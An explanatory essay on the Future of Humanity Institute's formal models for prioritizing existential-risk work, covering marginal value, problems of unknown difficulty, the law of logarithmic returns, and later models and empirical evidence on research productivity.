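# Formal models of cause prioritization and the timing of existential-risk work at the Future of Humanity Institute

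## The Future of Humanity Institute and the question of where extra work does most good

Cause prioritization is the comparison of whole fields of charitable or public effort, such as malaria control, education or the prevention of nuclear war, to decide which should get the next pound or year of work. Between 2014 and 2020 a few researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), chiefly Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, built simple mathematical models for prioritizing work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The models relate the chance of solving a problem to the money and labour spent on it, and they compare work done early with work done late. Most of the algebra is short, but nobody can test the premises against past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened.

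### The institute and its people

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, who was also funding a wider school of interdisciplinary research at Oxford. It was planned to run for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history, which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete. In the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they took on some less relevant academic work to pay the bills. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

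One of FHI's earliest discussions was about how to choose what to work on. According to Sandberg, the members accepted that they should leave many worthy topics to other people, or to the future, and go "where our marginal benefit was greatest". They sometimes acted on this. The ethics of human enhancement was FHI's first big subject, but most of the staff moved off it around 2010. By then the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and further papers looked likely to matter less than work on catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence.

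Several of the researchers had come to the subject from different directions. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill had brought together the ideas behind effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. One of Ord's early papers showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a careless choice can lose 99% of the possible benefit. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that the future could be so large that making it safer matters more than making it arrive sooner. Sandberg, Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand had pointed out that when an analyst puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake is far higher than that. Carl Shulman wrote with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong about races between AI projects, and Daniel Dewey joined in 2012 to work on AI safety.

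Cotton-Barratt was lead researcher of the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford. Katja Grace, then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, interviewed him on 24 March 2014. *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* records that the project had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff, some of them on FHI's payroll. It aimed to reach policymakers and philanthropists, and had a draft report on unprecedented technological risks. Writing that report had raised the question of how to estimate the returns on a project when nobody knows how hard it is, which Cotton-Barratt was now pursuing for its own sake.

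### What they were trying to decide

Few people worried about existential risk in 2014, and they had little money. They had identified several possible catastrophes, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the loss of control over advanced AI. A researcher who spent a year on one of these could not spend that year on the others.

An insurer would estimate a risk from past claims. A roughly comparable record exists for natural hazards, and FHI researchers later used palaeontological evidence to put an upper limit on the background rate of human extinction. This record is not much help in estimating the risk from a technology that nobody has built yet. A planner also needs to know how far extra work would lower the probability of catastrophe, which depends on how hard the problem is.

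*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the opening post of Cotton-Barratt's series for the Global Priorities Project, gave four examples of hard problems: building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, producing a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody knows how hard these are even to within a factor of ten. Giving a laptop to every child is hard too, but a competent person could produce a decent estimate of the cost. Benefit-cost analysis, the standard tool for choosing between projects, favours those with the highest ratio of future benefits to present costs, so it needs a cost estimate that is missing for problems of the first kind. Cotton-Barratt replied that people fund or decline to fund fusion research anyway. Each such decision contains a judgement about the odds, which nobody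 can correct unless it is made explicit.

He was fairly wary of his own method. He told Grace that a modeller can leave out a factor without noticing, give too much weight to the factors included, or be "duped by thinking you have a formula". For effects in the distant future, he thought the best quantitative models of the day might well be worse than qualitative argument. He wanted an explicit model to give people something they could disagree with precisely. That seems a reasonable standard for the models, though it is lower than readers might expect from the equations.

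### The economics in one example

All the models rest on four ideas from economics. In a hypothetical example, solving problem A would do 1,000 units of good, and the chance of solving it rises with total spending as follows.

| Total spent on A | Chance of solving A | Expected value | Added by the last million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| £2m | 16% | 160 | 60 |
| £3m | 20% | 200 | 40 |
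| £4m | 22% | 220 | 20 |

The *expected value* is the good at stake multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a 20% chance of 1,000 units counts as 200. Each additional million adds less than the one before, which economists call *diminishing returns*. The last column gives the *marginal value*, which is the expected good done by one extra unit of money or labour, given what others already contribute.

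Now suppose other people have already spent £3m on A, and a donor has another million to give. The first £3m was worth 200 units, an average of about 67 per million, but the fourth million would add only 20. Nobody has spent anything on problem B, which is just as important as A and a good deal harder. The first million spent on B would buy a 5% chance of success, worth 50 units. The donor's million would therefore do more good at B, despite A's better record.

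The last idea is the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the donor had done nothing. In this example, a second donor, also with a million, plans to fund B but will switch to A if someone else funds B first. If the first donor does nothing, the world gets 50 units from B. If the first donor funds B, the second pays for the fourth million of A, which adds 20 units, and the world gets 70. The first donor has funded something worth 50 units but made a difference of 20. This happens often in small communities whose members read the same arguments, because they notice the same funding gaps.

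The same numbers illustrate why someone would pay for research into priorities. A donor who ignores the second donor, and cannot tell which option is worth 50 and which 20, can only choose at random. That yields 35 on average, 15 less than the best choice, so learning which option is better is worth up to 15 units. Sandberg gives the general rule that such research is worth up to half the difference between the best action and the second best. He also states the belief that made this rule seem important at FHI, which is that in many fields the best option may be worth many times as much as the second best. If that is wrong, and most sensible options are about equally good, there is much less to gain from cause prioritization. Cotton-Barratt told Grace that he expected the range to be quite large, "but not absolutely enormous".

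### Cause prioritization in 2014

Very little cause prioritization research was being done when Grace surveyed the field for *Cause prioritization research* (2014). She spoke to eight people in or near the field and added up what she could find. She counted three nonprofits whose main business was searching for the best causes, with a combined budget of about $3 million a year. The Copenhagen Consensus Center, which commissions economists to rank policies, had $1 million to $2 million of this. GiveWell Labs, a branch of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had about $1.2 million. The Global Priorities Project had one researcher. Outside these three, Gordon Irlam wrote his *Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy* in 20 to 60 hours of spare time a year. Some larger organizations did related work for other purposes. For example, the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, with 15 people,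 calculated the costs and benefits of policy options for a single state. Grace estimated that all deliberate cause prioritization probably received less than $10 million a year, while Americans gave $316 billion to charity in 2012.

She also estimated what such research might be worth. If $5 million of research improved the use of 0.1% of some $300 billion in yearly giving by 5%, and the improvement lasted ten years, the gain would equal $150 million of extra donations. The arithmetic is right, but Grace's own list of reasons why such research is neglected gives grounds for doubting that it would influence 0.1% of philanthropy. Philanthropists often pick their cause long before they have serious money, they may not care much about total social value, and they have learned to distrust people who offer them advice. She also noted that the scarcity of such work is some evidence against its worth.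 Her interviewees mostly came out of effective altruism, as she did, and she warned readers not to count their agreement as independent confirmation. The careers charity 80,000 Hours made a similar admission in *Which cause is most effective?*, which rated cause prioritization highly as a cause. The charity's parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism, supported that work.

The few people working on cause prioritization disagreed about how to do it. GiveWell Labs stayed close to concrete funding opportunities, while the Global Priorities Project was willing to pursue abstract research. Irlam thought persuading funders was the urgent task. Cotton-Barratt and the independent researcher Paul Christiano thought persuasion would go better once there was a better product. Cotton-Barratt admired the Copenhagen Consensus Center, but he told Grace that its method was weak at evaluating speculative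 work, which is a serious gap for anyone mainly concerned with existential risk.

People did share an informal checklist. GiveWell (2013) announced in May that GiveWell Labs would look for causes with high potential impact that other philanthropists had largely left alone. In another post from about the same time, GiveWell said it would weigh an issue's importance together with "its tractability and its room for more funding". That December, Ben Todd (2013) set out 80,000 Hours' approach in *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*. The criteria are now usually called scale (some funders say importance), which is how much good solving a problem would do; tractability, which is how readily it yields to more resources; and neglectedness, which is how few resources it has.

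In the example above, B beats A for the next million on neglectedness alone, despite being less tractable. But the checklist gives no rule for how much neglect makes up for how much difficulty, so a person could score two causes on all three headings and still not know which to fund. Cotton-Barratt later supplied definitions under which the three factors multiply to give a marginal value. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the charity credited him in particular and said that the underlying mathematics were "now properly explained". The formal model thus came after the way of thinking it justified. By 2016 FHI had written that way of thinking into its own mission statement, which Sandberg reprints. The institute would take up questions that were critically important, unduly neglected, and open to some useful new insight.

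### How the work came out

Few of these models appeared in academic journals. Cotton-Barratt presented the work on problems of unknown difficulty in a talk at Good Done Right, a conference in Oxford, in July 2014, and then in a series of web posts. The following February, he brought the series together in *Project overview* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). His paper on dividing effort between early and late risks, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, is listed among the Future of Humanity Institute's publications as Technical Report 2015-2, issued jointly with the Global Priorities Project. Sandberg's history of the institute cites two web pages for its work on problems of unknown difficulty.

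The refereed papers address the question of where extra work does most good somewhat less directly. In 2016, Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Cotton-Barratt wrote in *Risk Analysis* about why societies protect unpredictable victims less than predictable ones. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Sandberg wrote in *Global Policy* about prevention, response and resilience as layers of defence against extinction. Ord's book *The Precipice*, also from 2020, presented existential risk to general readers.

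Readers did criticize the posts informally. When the Global Priorities Project post went up on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practise a spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. The objection was fair, because the model assumed that the problem could be solved. Cotton-Barratt replied that he should have said so, and that for a problem that may be impossible, one multiplies the value of the work by the chance that the problem can be solved. Another reader asked what the model added, in a choice between fusion and AI safety, to a hunch about which was easier. Cotton-Barratt promised real examples in later posts, though a referee might have asked for them before publication.

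## The chance of solving one problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's first model covers a single problem and leaves aside how much good solving it would do. It assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D, the total resources needed to solve it. The problem stays unsolved until spending reaches D, and further spending adds nothing. Ex post (once the outcome is known), a graph of success against spending is therefore a single step from zero to one. Nobody knows beforehand where the step will come, so ex ante (before the work starts) the chance of success rises gradually with spending. Most of the modelling consists of choosing a sensible shape for that rise.

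He had one-off problems in mind. Answering a research question for the first time can take enormous effort, even though answering it again is trivial, and a campaign to change a political system may be similar. By contrast, a proofreader who has timed a few pages can predict the time for a whole book fairly well, because slow and quick pages average out. Breaking a research question into parts doesn't make it as easy to predict the total effort, since one part may hold nearly all the difficulty.

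The model also works only if the user is very unsure of D's value. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no tenfold range, such as £10 million to £100 million, should hold more than 30% of the probability. He was happy for people to adjust the 30%.

### Two ways to describe ignorance

Suppose first that a person knows almost nothing about the problem, including whether to measure it in thousands of pounds or in billions. Their beliefs about D should then keep the same shape whatever the units. Statisticians call this a scale-free prior, and it has to follow a power law, in which the probability density is proportional to D raised to some fixed power. If people have already spent z without success, D must be larger than z. What remains is a Pareto distribution, under which the chance that D exceeds some larger amount d is

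(z/d)^α

The shape parameter α is positive, and a small α means a large chance that the problem is extremely hard. Differentiating shows that one more unit of resources has an α/z chance of solving the problem, where z is the total spent so far. Doubling that total has a 1 − 2^−α chance of solving it, or about 29% when α is 0.5, however much has already been spent.

Fallenstein and Mennen had already proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose artificial intelligence. Cotton-Barratt thought it a good starting point, but he knew of no way to derive α from first principles and hoped somebody would estimate it from a broad class of solved problems. He also saw a problem in the distribution's implication that there is a real chance of success at every minute, since researchers can often tell that they are nowhere near an answer.

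His alternative is cruder and easier to use. He thought that most people's beliefs about the difficulty rest on too many scraps of evidence for anyone to write down the true distribution. But if people are unsure even of the order of magnitude, their beliefs should form a smooth and fairly broad hump when graphed on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. Any short stretch of such a hump is roughly flat, so he replaced the hump with a flat-topped box. This box model spreads the difficulty evenly on a logarithmic scale between x, the total at which a solution first becomes plausible, and y, the top of the plausible range. In his illustration, the box was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range, but it could fit other people's beliefs less well.

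The algebra takes three steps, using natural logarithms.

1. The box has width w = ln(y/x), and its area must equal 1, so its height is 1/w. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is the fraction of the box to the left of z, which is **ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)**.
2. The slope of that expression is the marginal chance of success from one more unit at z, as judged before any work begins. It equals **1/(zw)**.
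3. Suppose that people have spent z, would have recognized a solution, and have not seen one. They can cut off everything to the left of z and scale up the rest so that its area is 1 again. The chance of success from the next unit is then **1/(z(ln y − ln z))**.

The first formula describes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total resources adds the same expected benefit. The returns are logarithmic ex ante entirely because the amount of resources needed to solve the problem is unknown, and the actual benefit still arrives all at once when that amount is reached.

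### An example with numbers

A hypothetical research problem might take as little as £1 million of work to solve, or as much as £10 billion. The box covers four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold range holds 25% of the probability and the problem passes the 30% test. A box passes only if y is at least about 2,150 times x, which means claiming to be very uncertain about the problem's difficulty. Here w is about 9.21, and each doubling of the total adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

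The table gives the marginal chance per extra £1 million at four levels of past spending. The last column uses a Pareto distribution with α = 0.145, chosen to match the box at £10 million.

| Total spent so far | Chance of success by then | Marginal chance, judged at the outset | Marginal chance after failure so far | Pareto, after failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10m | 25% | 1.09% | 1.45% | 1.45% |
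| £100m | 50% | 0.109% | 0.217% | 0.145% |
| £1bn | 75% | 0.011% | 0.043% | 0.015% |
| £9bn | 99% | 0.001% | 0.105% | 0.002% |

A planner who draws up the whole budget in advance should use the third column, where the marginal chance falls exactly tenfold between £10 million and £100 million. A donor who arrives when the problem is still open should use the fourth, where it falls by a factor of only 6.7, because the easy possibilities have been ruled out and each remaining level of difficulty is now more probable.

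The bottom of the fourth column looks wrong. The marginal chance after failure falls until spending reaches about 37% of y and then rises, so a million pounds looks more useful after £9 billion of failure than after £1 billion. This comes from treating y as a hard limit. If the problem must be solved by £10 billion, anyone who has spent £9 billion without success is very close to the answer. Few people would be so confident about the top of a range they had more or less guessed. The Pareto distribution avoids this fault because it has no upper limit. Cotton-Barratt still preferred to ask people for an upper bound, which he thought they would find easier than naming a value of α. That seems right, but the estimate is only safe to use while spending is well below the bound.

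When spending is in the lower half of the box, the two models give similar answers, which depend mostly on 1/z.

### Where the premises fail

Cotton-Barratt named two situations in which people can be very unsure of D without getting logarithmic returns. One is a project with a large routine part. Suppose the problem above also requires £1 billion of ordinary construction, at a known cost. The first £1 billion then adds nothing to the chance of success, and the next £100 million raises it to 50%. A donor who looked only at the marginal increase in that chance would never give any of the first billion.

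The other is a slow method that is certain to work. If £1 billion of repetitive labour would definitely solve the problem, then solving it cannot cost more than that. The 25% probability previously assigned to difficulties above £1 billion moves to exactly £1 billion. Returns are logarithmic up to that point, where the chance of success jumps from 75% to 100%.

Both distributions also assume that the problem can be solved. Cotton-Barratt would multiply the value of the work by the chance that this is true, and that chance should fall as failures accumulate. If it starts at 50% in the example, it falls to one in three after £100 million without success, and the marginal chance of success per million is 0.072% instead of 0.217%. After £9 billion without success, the chance that the problem can be solved is about 1%, and the marginal chance is 0.001%. This removes the strange rise at the end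 of the fourth column. In this example, an initial 10% chance of impossibility is enough to do so, which is a good reason to include one.

A more general doubt is that logarithmic returns may be only a starting assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. Thomas Kwa (2022) used logarithmic returns to compare problems in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, and a reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the model is "essentially an ignorance prior". The reader gave the example of the COVID vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the disease appeared. Going from $1 million to $2 million would plainly not have given an appreciable chance of success, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Anyone could have seen beforehand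 that the two doublings would be worth very different amounts.

This is the routine-cost case again, on a huge scale. The same reader added that early work is often valuable because it attracts later money, which can restore roughly logarithmic expected returns. That didn't apply to the vaccine, since far more than $2 million was obviously coming whatever the early work achieved. The objection doesn't affect the formulas for problems nobody understands, but it means a funder should first ask whether any large part of the cost is already known. Existential-risk work also has such costs, for instance when a safeguard has to be manufactured and delivered.

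In the discussion under Kwa's post, one participant imagined a high school student who has worked for 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty, and thought that the next 100 hours would probably have more than a 1% chance of solving it. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student had run out of tools and could not learn new ones. The box model supports the first view. It gives doubling the student's effort less than a 1% chance of success only if y is at least about 10^30 times the effort already spent, and nobody would choose a bound that high. The second view requires believing that the problem is probably impossible for this student with their current methods, however long they work.

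### The trouble with a single best guess

People usually reason from a single estimate of how hard a problem is. Suppose the world will spend £100 million on the problem in the example, a group of donors could add £50 million, and their best guess is that a solution takes £120 million. If that guess is treated as certain, their money raises the chance of success from 0 to 100%. In the box model it raises the chance by ln(1.5)/9.21, or 4.4 percentage points, so relying on the best guess overstates their effect more than twentyfold.

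A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum made this objection in May 2024, particularly about problems in AI alignment. The contributor conceded that hardly anyone makes the mistake so openly, and recommended a "moderate fatalism", in which donors expect to make no difference but give anyway if the small chance of making one is worth the price.

Cotton-Barratt answered that a single figure can just as well understate the effect. If the donors' best guess had been £500 million, they would have concluded that their £50 million was useless, when by the same formula it still adds 4.4 points. He seems clearly right about this. Nor is it obvious which figure deserves to be called the best guess. The median difficulty in the example is £100 million, while the mean is about £1.1 billion, because a few very expensive possibilities pull it up. Two careful people could summarize identical beliefs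 with numbers more than ten times apart. (With a Pareto distribution whose α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.)

He also pointed out that extra work often brings forward a solution that would have arrived anyway. The benefit is then the time saved, which can grow smoothly with spending even if everyone knows D. The all-or-nothing version is right when the solution has a deadline, such as a safeguard that must be ready before a dangerous technology arrives.

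A later model from Forethought, a research group that studies how the long-term future might go well, puts the uncertainty in a different place. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) starts with a campaigner who thinks a city bill has a 50% chance of passing. In one version, the council members are undecided. In the other, they will all follow the mayor, who has already made a decision that the campaigner doesn't know. Lobbying the members looks much more useful in the first version, though the odds are the same.

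To formalize this, suppose that a unit of effort always shifts the log-odds of success by the same small amount k. (The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) If the true chance is p, the effort raises it by k·p(1 − p), which is largest at even odds and close to nothing when the outcome is nearly settled. Now let p be uncertain, with mean m. The expected gain is

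k·[m(1 − m) − the variance of p]

Variance is never negative, so for a given mean, uncertainty about the true chance can only reduce the value of effort. If the campaigner is sure that p is 50%, the gain is 0.25k. If p is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the gain is 0.0475k, or 81% less. Forethought applied the formula to the chance that a surviving civilization reaches a mostly great future, and found that uncertainty cut the expected effect of a unit of work by about 60%.

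This result is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's reply, though it sounds stronger than the reply allows. Forethought holds the average chance of success fixed and varies the uncertainty around it. A donor who replaces a guess about D with a distribution usually changes the average chance as well, and the correction can then go either way. The 60% figure also depends on the author's subjective distribution for a question with almost no data, and on k being the same whether the outcome is nearly hopeless or nearly certain. Forethought acknowledges that k varies enormously between problems and can vary within one, and doesn't offer the model as a general method. The model is probably most useful as a warning that "even odds" can describe two very different situations.

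### When failure may mean a bad approach

In the box model, failure shows only that D is larger than z. Cotton-Barratt knew that real resources are not all alike and that researchers can be lucky or unlucky, but he did not expect this to change the results much. It matters a good deal in a later model by the economist Wu (2026). *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* separates the difficulty of a problem from the quality of the approaches people try.

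In this model, a solver can think up a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach has a known probability of being valid, independently of the others, and a flawed approach never works. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach produces a solution at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver divides a fixed amount of effort per unit of time among approaches and wants the solution soon. After a long failure, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

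If the solver knows the difficulty, the best plan is to work on one approach until a fixed amount of effort has produced nothing, then drop it for good and start another. When the difficulty is unknown, Wu proves that the solver should go back to abandoned approaches. The solver works on a new approach until it has had as much effort as each of the old ones, divides effort equally among all of them until each has received a set amount, and then thinks up another. The set amount rises with each new approach.

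In one of Wu's numerical examples, an approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast on an easy problem. The solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and the same on the second, then 0.13 units on both together, and then starts a third. By Wu's formulas, the first failure raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 60% and lowers the chance that the first approach is valid from 75% to 41%. After the second failure, the problem is 69% likely to be hard, and the chance that the first approach is valid rises slightly, to 43%, because it now seems more likely that the approach failed because the problem is hard. The expected speed of success on the first approach still falls while the solver works on the second, but the solver returns to it because the prospects of a new approach have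 also become worse.

In the same example, the chance of success depends on how effort is divided between approaches as well as on the total, z. If a solver has put 2.12 units of effort into one approach, the chance of a solution by then was 70%, and a solver who has failed should think the problem 57% likely to be hard. If the same effort was split equally between two approaches, the figures are 81% and 69%. A funder who knew only the total could not tell which figures applied. The box model does not represent how effort is divided, and Cotton-Barratt's assumption that luck and the mix of resources matter little looks doubtful for research. The assumption may matter less when the uncertainty about D covers four orders of magnitude and the choice of approaches changes the chance of success by about ten percentage points.

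Wu's results on giving up are more surprising. If hard problems can be solved, but only slowly, the solver should never stop thinking up new approaches, even if a problem known to be hard would not have been worth starting. After enough failure, the solver becomes convinced that every approach so far was flawed. Work on a flawed approach gives no evidence about the problem's difficulty, so the solver's belief about the difficulty drifts back to where it began, when a new approach was worth trying. If hard problems are impossible, the solver stops thinking up new approaches after some finite number. This fits the student above, whose prospects depended less on the hours spent than on whether a new method could still be found.

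The model has only two levels of difficulty, and Wu does not test it on the history of any real problem. Wu also considers an investor who cannot observe which approaches an entrepreneur is pursuing and who offers a fixed share of the reward for success. The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of coming up with new ideas but receives only part of the benefit, and so stays too long with each idea and tries too few. If grant-funded researchers behave in the same way, a given sum buys a smaller chance of success than it would under the best plan, and a long record of spending without results is weaker evidence that the problem is hard.

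## Diminishing returns across a whole research field

In the box model, returns are smooth only in expectation. Returns to funding a whole field may be steadier, because a field has many problems and researchers solve some of them along the way. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that such fields tend to have logarithmic returns in practice as well as in expectation, so that each doubling of total resources produces the same benefit. He called this a law in the same sense as Moore's law, meaning a good first approximation. His main example was a research field, but he thought lobbying for a range of related policies, or making successive improvements in an industry, might follow the same pattern.

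In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt set out the premises. The field must contain many one-off problems that are not too alike, with difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. A problem's difficulty must not correlate strongly with the benefit of solving it. The benefits must also not be too heavy-tailed, which rules out a field where one discovery is worth far more than the next best. Progress in such a field would be mostly one big jump, and he suggested returning to the single-problem model there.

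### Why each tenfold range gives a similar benefit

Suppose a field has 30 problems that cost between £1 million and £10 million each, 30 that cost between £10 million and £100 million, and 30 that cost between £100 million and £1 billion. Harder problems are no more valuable on average, so each group is worth the same, say 300 units. If the difficulties are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the first group costs about £120 million to solve, the second £1.2 billion and the third £12 billion. A field that solves the easiest problems first therefore gains 300 units each time its total spending rises about tenfold.

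Cotton-Barratt calls this order difficulty-based selection. It would suit people who could tell how hard each problem was but not how much benefit solving it would bring. People who knew both would use optimal selection, taking the problems with the highest ratio of benefit to cost first. If difficulties vary much more than benefits do, these ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, and each tenfold band in a central range holds a similar total benefit. A band where the ratio is ten times lower takes ten times the resources to produce the same benefit, so returns are again roughly logarithmic. He thought this might explain why people's quality of life seems to rise with the logarithm of what they consume, since they buy clean drinking water long before a mansion.

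People who knew nothing about the problems would use naive selection, working on all of them in parallel with equal resources. Real researchers know something, so Cotton-Barratt expected their results to lie between those of optimal and naive selection. He conjectured, without proof, that the best rule for people who know the problems' benefits but not their difficulties is to work on all of them at once, giving each resources in proportion to its benefit.

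The result depends heavily on the premise about correlation. If benefit rises with the square root of difficulty, a problem 100 times as hard is worth ten times as much. Each tenfold range of difficulty then yields about 3.2 times as much benefit as the one below it, and total benefit grows with the square root of total resources. If the easiest problems are the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt accepted they sometimes are, returns diminish faster than the law predicts.

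### A field of 100 problems

To see how far naive selection departs from the law, Cotton-Barratt tried some simple cases in a spreadsheet. In one, a field has 100 equally valuable problems. The first has difficulty 1 and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest has difficulty 125. He gave the total difficulty as 2,484, which is the sum for the first 99 problems; the total for all 100 is 2,610. His other figures for this field are right.

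When researchers working in parallel solve problem k, every harder problem has received the same effort as problem k. If d_k is the difficulty of problem k, the total spent is

(d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k) + (100 − k)·d_k

For k = 16 this comes to 198, so researchers have solved 16 problems after spending 200 units. The next solution requires another (100 − k)(d_(k+1) − d_k), or 8.7 units. The table compares this with working from easiest to hardest, which is optimal here because all the benefits are equal.

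| Total resources | Solved in parallel | Cost of next solution | Solved easiest first | Cost of next solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 8.7 | 49 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 33.9 | 80 | 49.6 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 47.1 | 94 | 98.1 |

Under the law, marginal value should fall by a factor of 5 between 200 and 1,000 units, and by a factor of 2 between 1,000 and 2,000. If researchers work on the easiest problems first, it falls by factors of 4.5 and 2.0, which is close to the law. If they work on the problems in parallel, it falls by factors of only 3.9 and 1.4, because each problem they finish leaves more resources for the others, which then advance faster.

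Spreading the problems more widely reduces the discrepancy. With 200 problems, each again 1.05 times as hard as the last, Cotton-Barratt found that marginal value fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units. (A stricter count gives 1.97, because the 36th solution arrives just after the 1,000th unit.) He suspected the discrepancy was an artefact anyway. A field occasionally has a fixed list of tasks to finish, as mathematicians had when they classified the finite simple groups, but more often the work turns up new questions.

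The parallel model also departs from the law at the start. In the field of 100 problems, researchers use 100 units before they solve the first one, and they then need only about 5 more to solve a second. A funder who judged the field on its first 100 units would stop funding it just before its most productive period.

### Evidence from science and industry

If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its output should grow linearly over time. This prediction is easier to check than the law itself. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher used it in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, where he observed that "first-rate" discoveries accumulated at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, and inferred logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt reached the law from theory before he knew of Rescher's work, which makes the agreement somewhat more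 impressive. But the evidence depends on who decides which discoveries are first-rate. If historians tend to pick about the same number from each decade, progress will look linear regardless of how fast resources grew.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the principle on 19th-century mathematics and physics, measuring input by the number of people working in each field and output by the number of first-rate contributors. He found that the principle held except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law fitted better. Under a square-root law, a tenfold rise in total resources cuts marginal value by a factor of about 3.2, compared with 10 under the logarithmic law. The logarithmic fit was loose even outside the early phases, because the relation between the logarithm of manpower and the number of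 first-rate contributors fluctuated a great deal. When he instead measured output in mathematics by counting new formulas, theorems and axioms, he found constant or increasing returns. Cotton-Barratt cited the square-root result as a sign of where his own law fails, though he doubted that a count of notable people measured progress well.

Drug approvals are a cleaner case. Cotton-Barratt noted that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly with time, despite exponentially growing resources. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that between 1970 and 2014 drug companies' research effort rose ninefold and approvals per unit of effort fell fivefold, so annual approvals did not quite double. That is close to the constant annual rate the law predicts. But approvals are a crude measure, since a trivial drug counts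 as much as a major one. Cotton-Barratt also accepted that the easy discoveries running out might not be the only cause.

His other industrial example was the experience curve. Each time a manufacturer's output of a product doubles, the unit cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage. The law predicts this if the effort spent on learning to cut costs is proportional to production, and if improvements multiply, so that two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost reduce it to a quarter together. If semiconductor production also grows exponentially, Moore's law follows. Cotton-Barratt therefore attributed Moore's law and the slow progress in new drugs to the same mechanism, although people usually treat them as opposites. The explanation is elegant, but he counted drugs one at a time and measured chip improvements in percentages, and the law becomes hard to refute if an analyst can choose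 the unit after seeing the curve.

### The value of extra medical research

Cotton-Barratt wanted the law partly to estimate the value of extra research when it mostly makes results arrive sooner. As an illustration, he supposes that resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and that the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, or 0.6 months a year. Each 3% increase in the field's total resources is then worth 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy.

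Suppose a donor adds that 3% today, and everyone else's total keeps growing at 3% a year. After about 23 years the total has doubled, so the donor's contribution is half as large in proportion and the gain has shrunk to 0.3 months. Added up over all future years, the gain equals the full 0.6 months lasting about 34 years. An analyst who forgot that other people would eventually do the research would count the full 0.6 months in every future year.

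In the illustration, research accounts for the entire rise in healthy life expectancy, which surely overstates its effect. Bloom and colleagues cite a finding that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840, when there was very little medical research.

### Research productivity in the wider economy

Economists have much better data on research effort than Rescher had. In a 2020 study in the *American Economic Review*, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a growth rate, such as the yearly percentage increase in chip density, divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. Semiconductor research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density kept doubling every two years, so research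 productivity fell by a factor of 18. In the US economy as a whole, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, and at more than 85% of the firms in their sample. Cotton was an exception on one of their two measures.

These findings fit Cotton-Barratt's law better than the paper's title might suggest. Bloom and colleagues describe progress with a formula in which the growth rate of technology equals

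α·A^(−β)·S

Here A is the level of technology, S is current research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly past progress makes further growth harder. Adding up this growth over time makes A proportional to R^(1/β) once enough research has accumulated, where R is all the research effort so far. The logarithm of A therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of R, which is the law of logarithmic returns with benefits counted as percentage improvements.

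They estimate that β is 0.2 for semiconductors and 3.4 for the whole economy. By the formula, doubling all past research multiplies chip density by 32 but raises the economy's productivity by only about 23%. A funder choosing between two fields needs to know this difference but can't learn it from the law.

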